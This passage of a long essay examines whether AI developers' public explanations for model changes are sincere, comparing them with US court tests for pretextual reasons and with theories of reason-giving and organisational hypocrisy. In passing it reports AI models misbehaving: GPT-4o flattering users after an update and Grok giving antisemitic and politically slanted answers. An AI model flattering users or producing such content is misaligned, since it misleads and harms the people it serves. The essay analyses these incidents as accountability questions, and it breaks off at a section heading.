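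The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, is more demanding on paper. Signatories must keep a changelog describing "how and why" they updated their safety framework, and must give the EU's AI Office access to the updated framework within five business days. "Why" is closer than "justification" to a request for the reason the company actually acted on. But signatories owe this explanation to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary of the framework.

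The AI Office can demand further documents, and under the AI Act the European Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. European officials can therefore check whether an explanation is true much more effectively than California's can, if they ask for the drafts and board papers behind it. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to submit those papers along with its reasons.

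## How courts decide whether an official reason is the real one

When someone challenges a decision by an American federal agency in court, the agency usually has to hand over the papers behind it. Judges can then compare what officials said with what they did, which outsiders have rarely been able to do with OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after an unusually full comparison of this kind, the Supreme Court rejected a cabinet member's stated reason for adding a question to the census.

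### The census question

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which forbids drawing electoral districts that dilute minority votes. Courts use the number of voting-age citizens to decide whether a minority could form a majority in a district. The government already asked about citizenship in a yearly survey of about 2.6% of households, but the results had large margins of error and were not broken down by city block.

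The Census Bureau, which is part of Ross's department, advised against adding the question. It predicted that responses from noncitizen households would fall by 5.1% and recommended using records that other agencies already held. Ross replied that the records were missing for more than 10% of the population and decided to use both the records and the question.

Eighteen states, along with cities and campaign groups, sued. The government gave the court a file that included the Justice Department's request and the Bureau's analyses. It then added a new memo in which Ross said he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the file must be incomplete, and the judge ordered the government to complete it. The government then handed over more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

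Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the papers suggests that he was then thinking about voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request from anyone.

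The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the attorney general. Their letter of December 2017 drew heavily on material from Ross's staff and advisers. In it, the lawyers asked specifically for a census question, although an agency that needed data would normally just ask for the data. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting the need, the Justice Department declined.

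### A reasonable decision with a contrived reason

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Ross's decision was reasonable, and by a different five-to-four majority that his reason was not genuine. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

On the first point, Roberts wrote that the law left the choice to the secretary and that the evidence did not require a different one. Without the question, the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked. The Bureau believed its estimates would be good enough to give better data without the question, but it had not yet built the model to make them. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the decision was unreasonable whatever the motive, because the Bureau expected the question to stop 630,000 households from responding and to make the citizenship data less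 accurate.

On the second point, Roberts found no single step in the process improper, since new officials often arrive with a policy in mind, look for allies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He also accepted that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated reasons, including political ones. But enforcing the Voting Rights Act was the only reason Ross had given, and it seemed "to have been contrived". Ross had presented the question as a response to a routine request, although his department had gone to great lengths to obtain it. Roberts argued that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them, and that accepting invented reasons would defeat that purpose.

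The Court never found out what the real reason was. The trial judge had concluded only that it was unrelated to voting rights, and the plaintiffs had failed to prove that Ross meant to discriminate. Ross did not testify, because the Supreme Court had put his questioning on hold. So documents alone can be enough to show that a reason is a pretext, even if the real reason remains unknown.

However, a reason can pass this legal test without being the one that drove the decision. If voting rights had played some real part in Ross's thinking, the Court would probably have accepted his explanation, even if he had decided mainly for other reasons. OpenAI's explanation for releasing the flattering GPT-4o update was that users in its trial had liked it, which would pass easily because it was true. The Court would not have asked whether the rise in daily use decided the matter.

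### The dissenters' warning

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He thought the papers showed at most that Ross had several reasons, and wrote that a judge who already distrusted the administration could arrange them into "an eye-catching conspiracy web". The acting head of the civil rights division had drafted the request, and five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed it. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing the Bureau's advice, which Thomas thought he would not have done if his stated reason were a mere pretext.

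Thomas warned that almost any important decision would look suspicious under this kind of examination, because most involve political superiors, reluctant staff and opponents with something to gain. He cited the internet regulations that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2015. A dissenting commissioner had said the agency changed its position only because "President Obama told us to do so." Justice Samuel Alito added that any of about 1,000 trial judges might now order cabinet members to answer questions about their motives.

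The order of events counts against Thomas's reading, though he is right that 12,000 pages of anyone's internal papers will contain something awkward. Someone who wanted better voting rights data would have started with the office that enforces voting rights, but the department turned to that office only after two immigration offices. Thomas replied that the director of policy may have thought the data would be useful for immigration too. If so, the department had a motive that it left out of its announcement, and it still came to voting rights late.

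### The question comes back

The Supreme Court sent the decision back to Ross's department, which could in principle have tried again with a better reason. But the ruling came on 27 June 2019, and the government had repeatedly said it needed to finalize the form by the end of that month, as SCOTUSblog pointed out that day. Two weeks later, President Trump gave up and ordered agencies to share the citizenship records they already had, which was close to what the Census Bureau had originally recommended.

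Trump has wanted a citizenship question on the census since his first term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed one for the 2030 census. Axios' *Trump officials push citizenship question in test survey for 2030 census* (2026) had reported in February that a field test in Alabama and South Carolina was using a form with a citizenship question.

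The official reasoning has changed, and now starts from the use of the census to divide up seats in the House of Representatives. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau argues that whom it counts for this purpose depends partly on allegiance, and it would leave out noncitizens who lack permanent residency. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the Bureau would also stop asking about race and ethnicity, and that critics fear losing data used to enforce the Voting Rights Act, the law Ross had said he was trying to help enforce. A different secretary is now in charge, so the change is weak evidence of what Ross wanted in 2017, but Trump's interest in the question evidently did not depend on voting rights.

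The proposal was not yet final in mid-November, when The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reported nearly 150,000 public comments on it.

### Reasons that come too late

The Bureau may use a new reason in 2026 because it is making a new decision, but it could not have used one to defend the old decision. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was being reorganized. The commission said that earlier court rulings on the duties of trustees required this, but the Supreme Court found that they didn't. The commission then argued that its own experience of such deals justified the order. The Court refused to consider that reason because the commission had not based the order on it. The commission reconsidered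 the case, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in 1947.

This matters because Congress had given the decision to the commission, not to its lawyers or to judges. If a court upheld the order on a different ground, it would be guessing that the commission would have made the same decision for that reason.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to the government's decision to end a program that let about 700,000 people brought to the United States as children stay and work there. The acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, ended the program in September 2017, and the only reason she gave was that it was illegal. Nine months later, after three courts had found fault with her explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons. Nielsen said that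 doubts about the program's legality were enough reason to end it, that Congress should make such policies, and that the government needed to send a message about enforcing immigration law.

Roberts, again writing for the Court, refused to consider the new reasons. Because Nielsen had chosen to leave Duke's decision in place, she could only explain Duke's reason more fully. To rely on new reasons, she had to make a new decision. Roberts wrote that late justifications force courts and opponents "to chase a moving target", and that the public can be more confident in a reason if the agency did not think of it while defending a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule should apply only to arguments by an agency's lawyers, not to a memo by the secretary herself. Roberts answered that the problem was when the reasons were given, regardless of who gave them.

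The rule would have excluded Nielsen's memo even if she believed everything in it, and Roberts did not accuse her of lying. A court can therefore apply the rule by comparing two dated documents, without deciding what anyone thought. But an agency can repeat its decision with better reasons, as the commission did. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the rule would restrain the Department of Homeland Security for long.

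### What a false explanation suggests

In workplace discrimination cases, courts have to decide what someone's motive was. The leading case on false explanations is *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2000. Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked for a toilet seat manufacturer for 40 years when it fired him, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He showed he had kept the records properly and that the company had replaced him with younger men. He also testified that a senior manager had called him too old for the job. The jury believed him, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it thought he had not proved that age was the motive.

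The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Reeves. It held that if a worker has made a basic case that discrimination occurred and the jury finds the employer's explanation false, the jury may infer that the employer was hiding discrimination. People who lie about something important often do so because they are guilty. The employer also knows better than anyone why it fired the worker, so if it gives a false reason, it probably had no respectable one.

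The jury may draw this inference but doesn't have to. An employer might lie to hide something embarrassing but legal, such as a wish to give the job to the owner's nephew. An honest mistake about the attendance records would not be a lie.

The argument works less well for AI developers. A discrimination case concerns one forbidden motive, and the worker must produce some evidence of it before the employer's lie counts for much. A developer that gives a false reason could be hiding a wish to save money, gain users, please a politician or avoid a lawsuit, and the falsehood alone doesn't show which. For instance, if someone proved that xAI had invented its account of an unauthorized edit in May 2025, that would strengthen the suspicion that Musk was involved and, just as much, the suspicion that xAI was covering up for a senior engineer.

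### When a company misleads its investors

Private companies generally do not have to give reasons for their decisions, with exceptions such as California's SB 53. But a company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors, and the Supreme Court held in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991) that this includes misstating its reasons.

The directors of a bank urged its minority shareholders to approve a merger that would pay them $42 a share, which the directors called a "high" value. Doris Sandberg, one of the shareholders, said the directors didn't believe this and had backed the merger to keep their seats on the board. A jury agreed with her and found that the shares were worth $60.

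The Court reasoned that directors who give a reason make two factual claims: that they acted for this reason, and that what it says about the world is true. It saw no special difficulty in proving such a case, because boards usually leave records of why they acted. But it also held that investors cannot sue over a false motive alone. The statement must mislead them about its subject as well, in this case the value of the shares. Otherwise, people could bring expensive lawsuits merely to explore directors' consciences. (Sandberg lost in the end, because the merger could have gone through without the minority's votes.)

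Suppose a listed company says it shortened its chatbot's answers because users prefer short ones, when it only wanted to save money. Investors have no claim under this rule if users do prefer short answers, even though the stated reason is a pretext, but they may have one if users hate short answers and the company knows it. This is nearly the reverse of the census case, where the Court found the policy reasonable and objected only to the false reason. The difference makes sense because an agency owes the public a genuine justification, while securities law protects investors from losing money on false information.

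In *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion, such as that it never consulted a lawyer or that its lawyers disagreed. By the same logic, a developer that told investors it believed an update was safe could mislead them by omitting that its own safety team had objected.

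These rules have mattered more for Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue over false statements elsewhere, including in blog posts, if they show that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth and that the falsehood cost them money. The Securities and Exchange Commission can demand internal documents without a lawsuit from investors.

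Securities law does not protect Claude's users unless they also own shares, and it does not require Anthropic to explain every change to its models. A false explanation might matter to investors if it concerned a fault that was driving customers away, but probably not if it concerned a change in Claude's tone. Private plaintiffs must also usually describe the deception in detail, and persuade a judge that their case is strong enough to continue, before they can demand the documents that would prove it.

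### Applying the courts' tests to developers

The strongest evidence against Ross's account was that he was working on the question months before anyone requested it. Outsiders usually know when an AI developer's change took effect but not when the company decided on it. Former and current employees sometimes reveal the date of the decision, as one at Anthropic did for the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

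Shifting explanations are easy to spot in public statements but need careful interpretation. A person normally has her reason when she makes a decision, so a new one that appears after critics have discredited the old one deserves suspicion, as in *Regents*. Engineers, however, may need days to find the cause of a technical fault. OpenAI was right to drop its employee's early theory about the system prompt in April 2025, and holding it to its first explanation would have rewarded it for repeating a mistake. Small differences in emphasis, like those between Anthropic's statements about Claude Code, prove little.

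A departure from usual procedure suggests that someone badly wanted a particular result, though it doesn't show why. Outsiders can recognize a departure only if they know the usual procedure, and developers publish little about theirs. OpenAI's promise to let behavior problems block a launch gives outsiders a standard against which to judge later launches. xAI itself reported its departure from procedure, as a way of disowning the change.

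Outsiders can test whether a reason fits an action without any inside information, by asking what else the company would have done if the reason were real. OpenAI's stated reason for partly withdrawing its router, "to maximize choice", did poorly on this test. But the census case shows that a good fit proves little. Five justices agreed that Ross's question was a reasonable way to get the data he said he wanted. The evidence that this was not his real reason came from his staff's behavior, above all their search for someone to make the request. A competent communications department can nearly always find a reason that fits a product change, and outsiders seldom see the search.

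### What outsiders lack

The plaintiffs in the census case began with a file that supported Ross. They got the rest of the documents because the government had a duty to give the court a complete record, and its own extra memo showed that it hadn't. No AI developer has to compile such a record for the public, so outsiders can't challenge one as incomplete. They usually need a lawsuit, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, to get internal documents.

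Judges also presume that officials act properly, and look into their motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. Thomas traced this to respect for another branch of government, whose officers take an oath to support the Constitution. Outsiders have no such reason to defer to a company. They also don't have to reach a verdict, and can say that a pretext is 60% likely. But they can still make the mistake Thomas illustrated with a corkboard, connecting facts into a conspiracy because they already distrust the people involved. The risk may be greater for them than for judges, because their claims aren't tested by cross-examination and the company may be unable to answer without publishing confidential files.

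A developer's silence is harder to interpret outside a courtroom. If a party to a lawsuit deliberately destroys emails, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the emails were damaging to its case. But a developer that declines to publish its emails has done nothing unusual. Even an honest company may want to protect trade secrets, its users' privacy or its position in a lawsuit.

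## Whether giving reasons constrains a developer that does not mean them

A false reason can still be useful to outsiders if the company that gave it has to act consistently with it. Suppose a company says it shortened its chatbot's answers because users prefer short ones, when it really wanted to save money. A year later, its users want longer answers, which cost more. Because the company has publicly said that it follows users' preferences, it must pay for longer answers, explain why it won't, or hope that people have forgotten what it said.

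### Reasons reach further than decisions

In a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made the best-known argument that reasons bind the people who give them. He restates it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), observing that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that she would carry one whenever rain was forecast. If a man tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, the friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse, perhaps because he has run out of money, but because he gave that reason, he now needs to explain why.

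Courts also commit themselves by giving reasons. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because it violated the right to privacy. That reason applied to much more than contraception, and in 1973 the Court relied on it in *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion case. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since both lead other people to rely on what the speaker has said.

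A judge's published reason can constrain later arguments even if the judge did not believe it, because lawyers can quote it and the other side then has to explain it away. Schauer thinks judges often see the outcome they want first and look for legal support afterwards, and he calls the supposed importance of judicial candor "a substantial exaggeration".

But the commitment is only presumptive, and courts sometimes ignore it. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing agreements that kept homes from buyers of particular races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it. Taken literally, this reasoning would also have stopped courts from enforcing a racist will, or from removing a trespasser whom the owner had excluded because of race. The Court was unwilling to go that far, and Schauer notes that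 it "studiously avoided" mentioning *Shelley* in later cases of this kind. A court can also openly abandon a reason, as the Supreme Court did when it overruled *Roe* in 2022, after most of its members had been replaced.

Judges who know that their reasons can bind them in later cases may give narrow reasons, or none. An AI developer can do the same, and it has less to fear from being inconsistent. A court has to hear lawyers who are paid to find its old statements and cite them against it, but a developer doesn't have to answer someone who finds an old changelog entry and posts it on a forum.

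### Hypocrisy and the enlargement of the European Union

The political theorist Jon Elster reached a similar conclusion by studying how people argue in public assemblies, including the one that wrote France's constitution between 1789 and 1791. Delegates who cared only about their own interests could hardly admit it, so they had to appeal to the common good. Elster calls the effect of this pressure "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who has invoked a principle when it suited him looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it no longer does. If the principle matches his interests too perfectly, people will recognize it as a pretext, so he may have to choose one that partly conflicts with his interests. For example, a developer that opposes a regulation because of the expense might argue that rules should wait for evidence of harm, and then find it awkward to object once there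 is evidence.

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, who drew on Elster's work, applied the idea to the European Union's eastward expansion, where large sums of money were at stake. After the Cold War, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe wanted to join the EU. Several members expected to lose subsidies or face new competition, and they had much more bargaining power than the applicants. These members could already get most of the trade they wanted through association agreements, without admitting anyone. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries and began detailed negotiations with five of them, which Schimmelfennig lists as the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia.

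Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, argues that self-interest and bargaining power cannot explain why the EU agreed to expand eastward. Supporters of enlargement reminded the reluctant members that the EU had always described itself as a community open to Europe's liberal democracies. The opponents could not reject the applicants without appearing to reject the values they had claimed to hold, so they gave way. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. It works even on governments that never meant what they said about European unity, as long as they want to keep looking as if they did.

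All ten countries had joined by 2007, but this doesn't prove that shame was the cause. Governments also wanted stable neighbors, and some, especially Germany, expected to gain from new markets. The terms of entry suggest that entrapment was limited. Existing members found it hard to argue against admission in principle, but they could still bargain hard over the conditions. Farmers in the countries that joined in 2004 at first got a quarter of the direct payments that western farmers received, and existing members could restrict workers from most of the new members for up to seven years.

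Ukraine has tried the same approach. It applied for EU membership five days after Russia's invasion began in 2022, and President Zelenskyy has typically responded to obstacles by appealing to the EU's own values, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) find strong support for the theory in recent enlargements. Schimmelfennig, who invented the theory, is one of the paper's six authors, so the assessment is partly his own. They also warn that rhetorical action may work less well where populist parties reject the liberal values it relies on, since appealing to those values cannot shame a government that no longer professes them.

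The EU is close to an ideal setting for entrapment. Its members meet constantly and need one another's goodwill, and the countries applying to join had strong reasons to keep a record of members' past speeches. An AI developer's users don't meet its executives in person, but its employees do. If the company recruits people by describing its principles, employees may be the audience it would be most harmed by disappointing.

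### Believing one's own explanation

People can also come to act on a reason they invented to explain something they had already done. People are known to act out of habit, instinct or social convention and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that they often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires as their own. Suppose a man takes the longer route home out of habit and, when asked why, says he likes the trees. When he later looks for an apartment, he chooses one on a street with trees.

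Cushman thinks this is usually good. Habits and conventions contain useful information from past experience, but people can't reason with it until they put it in the form of beliefs and desires. The explanation is a fiction, since the man was not thinking about trees, but it may help him decide better in future.

The journal published Cushman's article together with replies, many of them critical. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that he "substantially over-reaches" in claiming that rationalizations are mostly right on average. It also argues that the benefits of rationalization are unlikely to extend to many important decisions. Other critics suggested that rationalization helps people mainly by making them predictable, and therefore better partners, or that it mostly protects their reputations.

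An invented reason can constrain a person even if it is inaccurate, as long as she goes on to follow it. The suggestion about predictability strengthens the case that giving reasons constrains people, because someone becomes predictable only by acting on the reasons she gives. The suggestion about reputation weakens that case, because a reason meant for an audience does not constrain her when nobody is watching.

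Cushman's theory concerns people who believe their own explanations, so it doesn't cover an executive who knowingly publishes a pretext. But a company's explanation also reaches employees who had no part in the decision. Someone who joins a year later may take the postmortem as an accurate account and design tests based on it. A test for flattery works just as well even if the person who promised it only wanted to calm the press.

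### Talk in place of action

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson gives the best grounds for doubting all this. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he starts from the fact that organizations depend on groups that want incompatible things. A company may have to promise high profits to one group and good jobs or less pollution to others. It cannot easily make a product that satisfies everyone, but it can satisfy some groups with what it says, others with what it formally decides, and the rest with what it does. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, more as a description than an accusation.

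His main example is a Swedish city that could afford only one large building project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects and put a school at the top, and during the campaign they said they would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last, and a month later they left it out of the budget. The only project the city carried out in the following year was a new town hall.

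Schauer would expect the campaign promise to have made the school harder to drop. Brunsson suggests that it made the school easier to drop, because the promise had already given something to the people who wanted one. He offers a similar explanation for why a liberal government, in power after 44 years of socialist rule, carried out the most extensive socialization of Swedish industry. In his account, its free-market talk reassured the supporters whom the policy might have alarmed. *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 2019) presents this as a general pattern in which organizations compensate for actions with contradictory decisions, and vice versa.

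An AI developer can tell its critics one thing and do another without any individual being a hypocrite. Its safety staff could write a sincere postmortem while its product staff pursued more daily users, with both groups doing their jobs in good faith.

Brunsson studied city governments, which cannot choose their voters, and thought industrial companies were usually better at concentrating on one goal. The largest AI developers now resemble those city governments more than industrial companies, because they have to satisfy investors, governments, worried parents and their own safety researchers.

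A developer can avoid openly disappointing anyone in other ways. It can give a reason so vague that nothing contradicts it. "To improve the experience", for example, is compatible with making answers longer or shorter. (A broad reason is different, because "We always follow users' preferences" covers many future decisions but is also clear about what it would require.) The developer can also withdraw a reason, saying that circumstances have changed, or keep the reason and add one that outweighs it, as the man in Schauer's example did when he ran out of money. Some of these moves are honest, so outsiders can't treat every departure from an old reason as proof that the developer never meant it.

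### When a past reason holds a developer back

Whether Schauer or Brunsson is right about a particular company depends largely on what it would lose by contradicting itself. As a rough rule, a past reason holds a developer back when

chance of being caught contradicting it × cost of being caught > gain from the change.

Only the extra damage a company suffers from contradicting its stated reason counts as a constraint. If customers would have been just as angry had the company never given a reason, the reason doesn't constrain it.

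Suppose the company with the short answers now wants to shorten them further, although its own trials show that users would like longer ones. Shortening them would save it $2 million in computing, but it would lose $10 million in subscriptions if people caught it contradicting its earlier reason. It will therefore hold back if the chance of being caught is more than 20%.

To catch the company, someone has to notice the change and then show that it conflicts with the earlier reason. If there is an 80% chance that someone notices, and then a 50% chance that they can show the conflict, the chance of catching the company is 40%. The expected cost is $4 million, twice the gain, so the company doesn't change the answers.

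A vague reason lowers the chance of showing the conflict, to an assumed 15% in the table, and a silent update lowers the chance of noticing the change, to an assumed 30%.

| Earlier reason | The change | Chance of being caught | Expected cost | Does the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Announced | 80% × 50% = 40% | $4 million | Yes |
| Vague | Announced | 80% × 15% = 12% | $1.2 million | No |
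| Precise | Silent | 30% × 50% = 15% | $1.5 million | No |
| Vague | Silent | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | $450,000 | No |

Either giving a vague reason or making the change silently is enough here to make the change worthwhile. But silence is also risky, because people are usually angrier when they discover a hidden change than when they read about it in an announcement. If secrecy doubled the cost of being caught to $20 million, the expected cost of a silent change after a precise reason would rise to $3 million, and the company would again decide against it. After a vague reason, the expected cost would be only $900,000, so the company would still go ahead.

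The company could also announce that it can no longer afford to give users what they prefer. Everyone would know about the contradiction, but some customers might forgive the company because it was frank. If the announcement cost $1 million in lost subscriptions, the company would still gain $1 million overall. So a stated reason may not prevent a change, but it can still force the company to admit what it is doing.

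The rule also treats the company as one person, but the people who make the decision may not be the ones who bear the losses. *Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (2026), an essay on law and incentives, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that helped the energy company Enron hide its debts. A small number of partners took the risk, and the whole firm collapsed. The essay concludes that people will keep cheating as long as they can personally gain from it and the monitoring or penalties are too weak. In the first row of the table, a manager might get a $50,000 bonus for cutting costs and face a 40% chance of losing $100,000 later. Her expected loss is $40,000, so she can expect to come out $10,000 ahead by making a change on which her employer should expect to lose $2 million.

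### OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic

In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had trusted too much in what users liked. The admission was clear enough for critics to quote when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back that August. But the people following the decision most closely were the subscribers who had demanded the model, so OpenAI lost little by contradicting itself and could have lost a lot by refusing them.

xAI's aim of being "maximally truth-seeking" is so vague that Musk could present almost any change to Grok as serving it. Publishing Grok's prompts made it easier to catch the company out, until it stopped updating them in November 2025.

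Anthropic's promise to pause was specific and well known, so the company could hardly have broken it quietly, and keeping it was about to become extremely expensive. Dropping the promise publicly was the least damaging option. The company's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models was much easier to keep, because Anthropic had not specified what counted as the model.

### Who does the constraining

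A stated reason constrains a developer by itself only if people inside the company follow it even when no outsider would find out if they didn't. Otherwise the pressure comes from reporters, courts or customers, who can use the reason against the developer. A reporter can quote it beside the new decision, and customers can cancel. Under securities law and California's SB 53, a false statement can lead to a penalty in some circumstances.

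The distinction matters because outside pressure fades as reporters move on to other stories. Once outsiders forget a stated reason, it has no effect unless the staff took it seriously. Outside pressure can also exist without any stated reason. The families suing OpenAI over suicides would have had a case even if OpenAI had never published a postmortem. Their lawsuits therefore shouldn't count as evidence that its explanations constrain it, unless the plaintiffs use the postmortem to prove that OpenAI knew of a danger.

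The best evidence that a company's own statements constrain it from within would be decisions never meant to become public, such as abandoning a profitable change because it conflicted with something the company had said. Outsiders rarely see these decisions. OpenAI's withdrawal of its o4-mini update in June 2025 comes fairly close, although the staff may have been thinking of the bad press the company had just received.

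Employees can also use a stated reason without believing that their bosses meant it. When the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the flattering update in April 2025, the test results were favorable and the team had only its own judgment to cite. After the postmortem, the team could have cited a public promise that behavior problems would block a launch. That would have made its objection harder to overrule, because an executive who did so would leave an embarrassing written record of going against the company's promise. No published account shows anyone at OpenAI using the promise this way.

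### Whether developers owe anyone sincerity

Legal scholars have debated whether judges need to be sincere, and the same question arises for companies if an insincere reason can restrain them. Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) argues that judges must believe the reasons they give, because the state backs their decisions with force and owes the people affected a justification they can understand and challenge. If a judge hides her real reasons, nobody can find the mistakes in them. Schwartzman allows exceptions only in extraordinary cases, such as when a judge has to apply a deeply immoral law.

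Schwartzman requires only that a judge believe her stated reason is enough to justify the decision. It need not be the reason she likes best, and she need not disclose the others. If she thinks either of two arguments would settle a case, and her colleagues accept only the one she likes less, she can base the opinion on that one and still be sincere in his sense.

By this standard, a company that shortened its model's answers to save money but announced that users prefer short ones would count as sincere if it thought that preference was a good enough reason by itself. The announcement would still be a pretext if the company knew that the preference had played no part in its decision. The standard suits judges because, as Schauer observes, lawyers read judicial opinions as justifications and seldom expect an accurate account of how the judge decided, but readers of a developer's postmortem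 do expect such an account.

Schwartzman also discusses a stricter standard, under which a speaker must disclose enough to avoid knowingly misleading people. He illustrates the difference with a story about Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed past him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. Athanasius answered, "Not far away," and rowed on. His answer was true, but it misled them. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* also lists a ban on misleading among a judge's obligations and treats fuller openness as an ideal. A ban on misleading is the better rule for developers because their explanations are more often incomplete than false.

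Schwartzman's main argument applies only weakly to AI developers, because a chatbot company can't send anyone to prison and most of its users can leave. It probably doesn't owe users a reason for every change. But Schwartzman also presumes that lying is wrong, and that presumption applies to companies as much as to judges, so a developer that chooses to explain itself shouldn't deceive people. *Corporate Sincerity* (2025) adds that a company's sincerity matters when it wants moral credit for doing the right thing. An insincere safety promise may protect users as well as a sincere one, but the company doesn't deserve the same praise for it.

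*Insincere Rules* argues that judges and other rule-makers can sometimes serve a law's purpose better by announcing a rule they don't mean. For example, a legislature that wants drivers to go no faster than 65 miles an hour, and knows they exceed every limit by ten, might set the limit at 55. This defense of insincerity depends on the rule-maker having a good purpose, which outsiders doubt when they suspect a developer of giving a pretext.

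*Reason-Giving in Court Practice* (Cohen 2012) examines what judges think they are doing when they give reasons. Mathilde Cohen, a legal scholar, and her colleagues watched ten days of deportation hearings in a French administrative court and interviewed seven judges. The judges said they wanted to help immigrants understand the decisions, but that they wrote mainly for the appeals court, to avoid being overturned, and one said several times, "I over-give reasons."

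Cohen concludes that a duty to give reasons can rarely guarantee any particular benefit, because the result depends on how the people giving them see the task. On that view, demanding sincerity from developers would achieve little if their staff saw a postmortem mainly as protection against lawsuits. But a judge who fears being overturned has a selfish motive to check that the law supports a deportation, and that check can help the immigrant too. A developer's staff would have a similar motive if someone regularly checked their explanations and could penalize them for mistakes.

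Krotoszynski (2022) warns in *On the Importance of Being Earnest* that judges who give insincere reasons will, over time, "fatally undermine" public confidence in their work, because they are unelected. Developers face a similar problem, and losing public confidence also makes being caught less damaging to them. A company loses customers over a contradiction only if they believed its earlier statements, so customers who already assume that every announcement is marketing won't cancel their subscriptions when the next one contradicts the last.

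## Which tests worked, and what they could not show

Outsiders can penalize a company for contradicting its stated reasons only if they can check what it says. In the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic cases, outsiders checked different claims with different kinds of evidence.

| Case | Claim tested | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Technical cause | Staff accounts | Largely confirmed for the April update; the March version's flattery remains unexplained |
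| GPT-4o's flattery | Why OpenAI launched the update | Staff accounts | Test users did prefer it; nobody has shown whether the rise in daily use decided the launch |
| GPT-4o's flattery | What OpenAI would do differently | Later conduct | Of eight promises, one kept, two partly kept, one broken, four uncheckable |
| Grok's praise of Hitler | Technical cause | Version history, dates of posts | Plausible for 8 July; does not explain the antisemitic answer of 5 July |
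| Grok's political slant | Why xAI revised the answers | Replayed prompts, Musk's posts | The prompts shifted the answers; Musk's complaints very probably led to at least one revision |
| Claude Code's decline | What happened | User logs | Anthropic confirmed a decline from March; the fall in February remains unexplained |
| Claude Code's decline | Why Anthropic lowered the default effort | Changelogs, staff statements | Speed was a concern from the start; the role of computing costs is unknown |
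| Model Spec | What OpenAI changed | Version history | The ban on encouraging self-harm survived word for word |
| Model Spec | Why OpenAI changed it | Version history, court documents | The aim of political neutrality predates Trump's election; the alleged engagement motive is unproved |
| Promise to pause | Why Anthropic dropped it | Staff account, earlier versions | Competition mattered, and so did design flaws missing from the announcement; the board's reasons are unknown |

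Outsiders had the most success establishing what happened and the least establishing why. They came closest to establishing a motive when Musk announced his own. In the other cases, the evidence ruled out some explanations, but at least two remained possible.

Version history was the easiest evidence to collect and recheck, but it contains only what a developer chose to publish. Outsiders ran only one real experiment, the replay of Grok's prompts. Only staff accounts described how decisions were made internally, and readers can't verify most of them. Court documents have so far provided mainly allegations.

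### How much a piece of evidence should count

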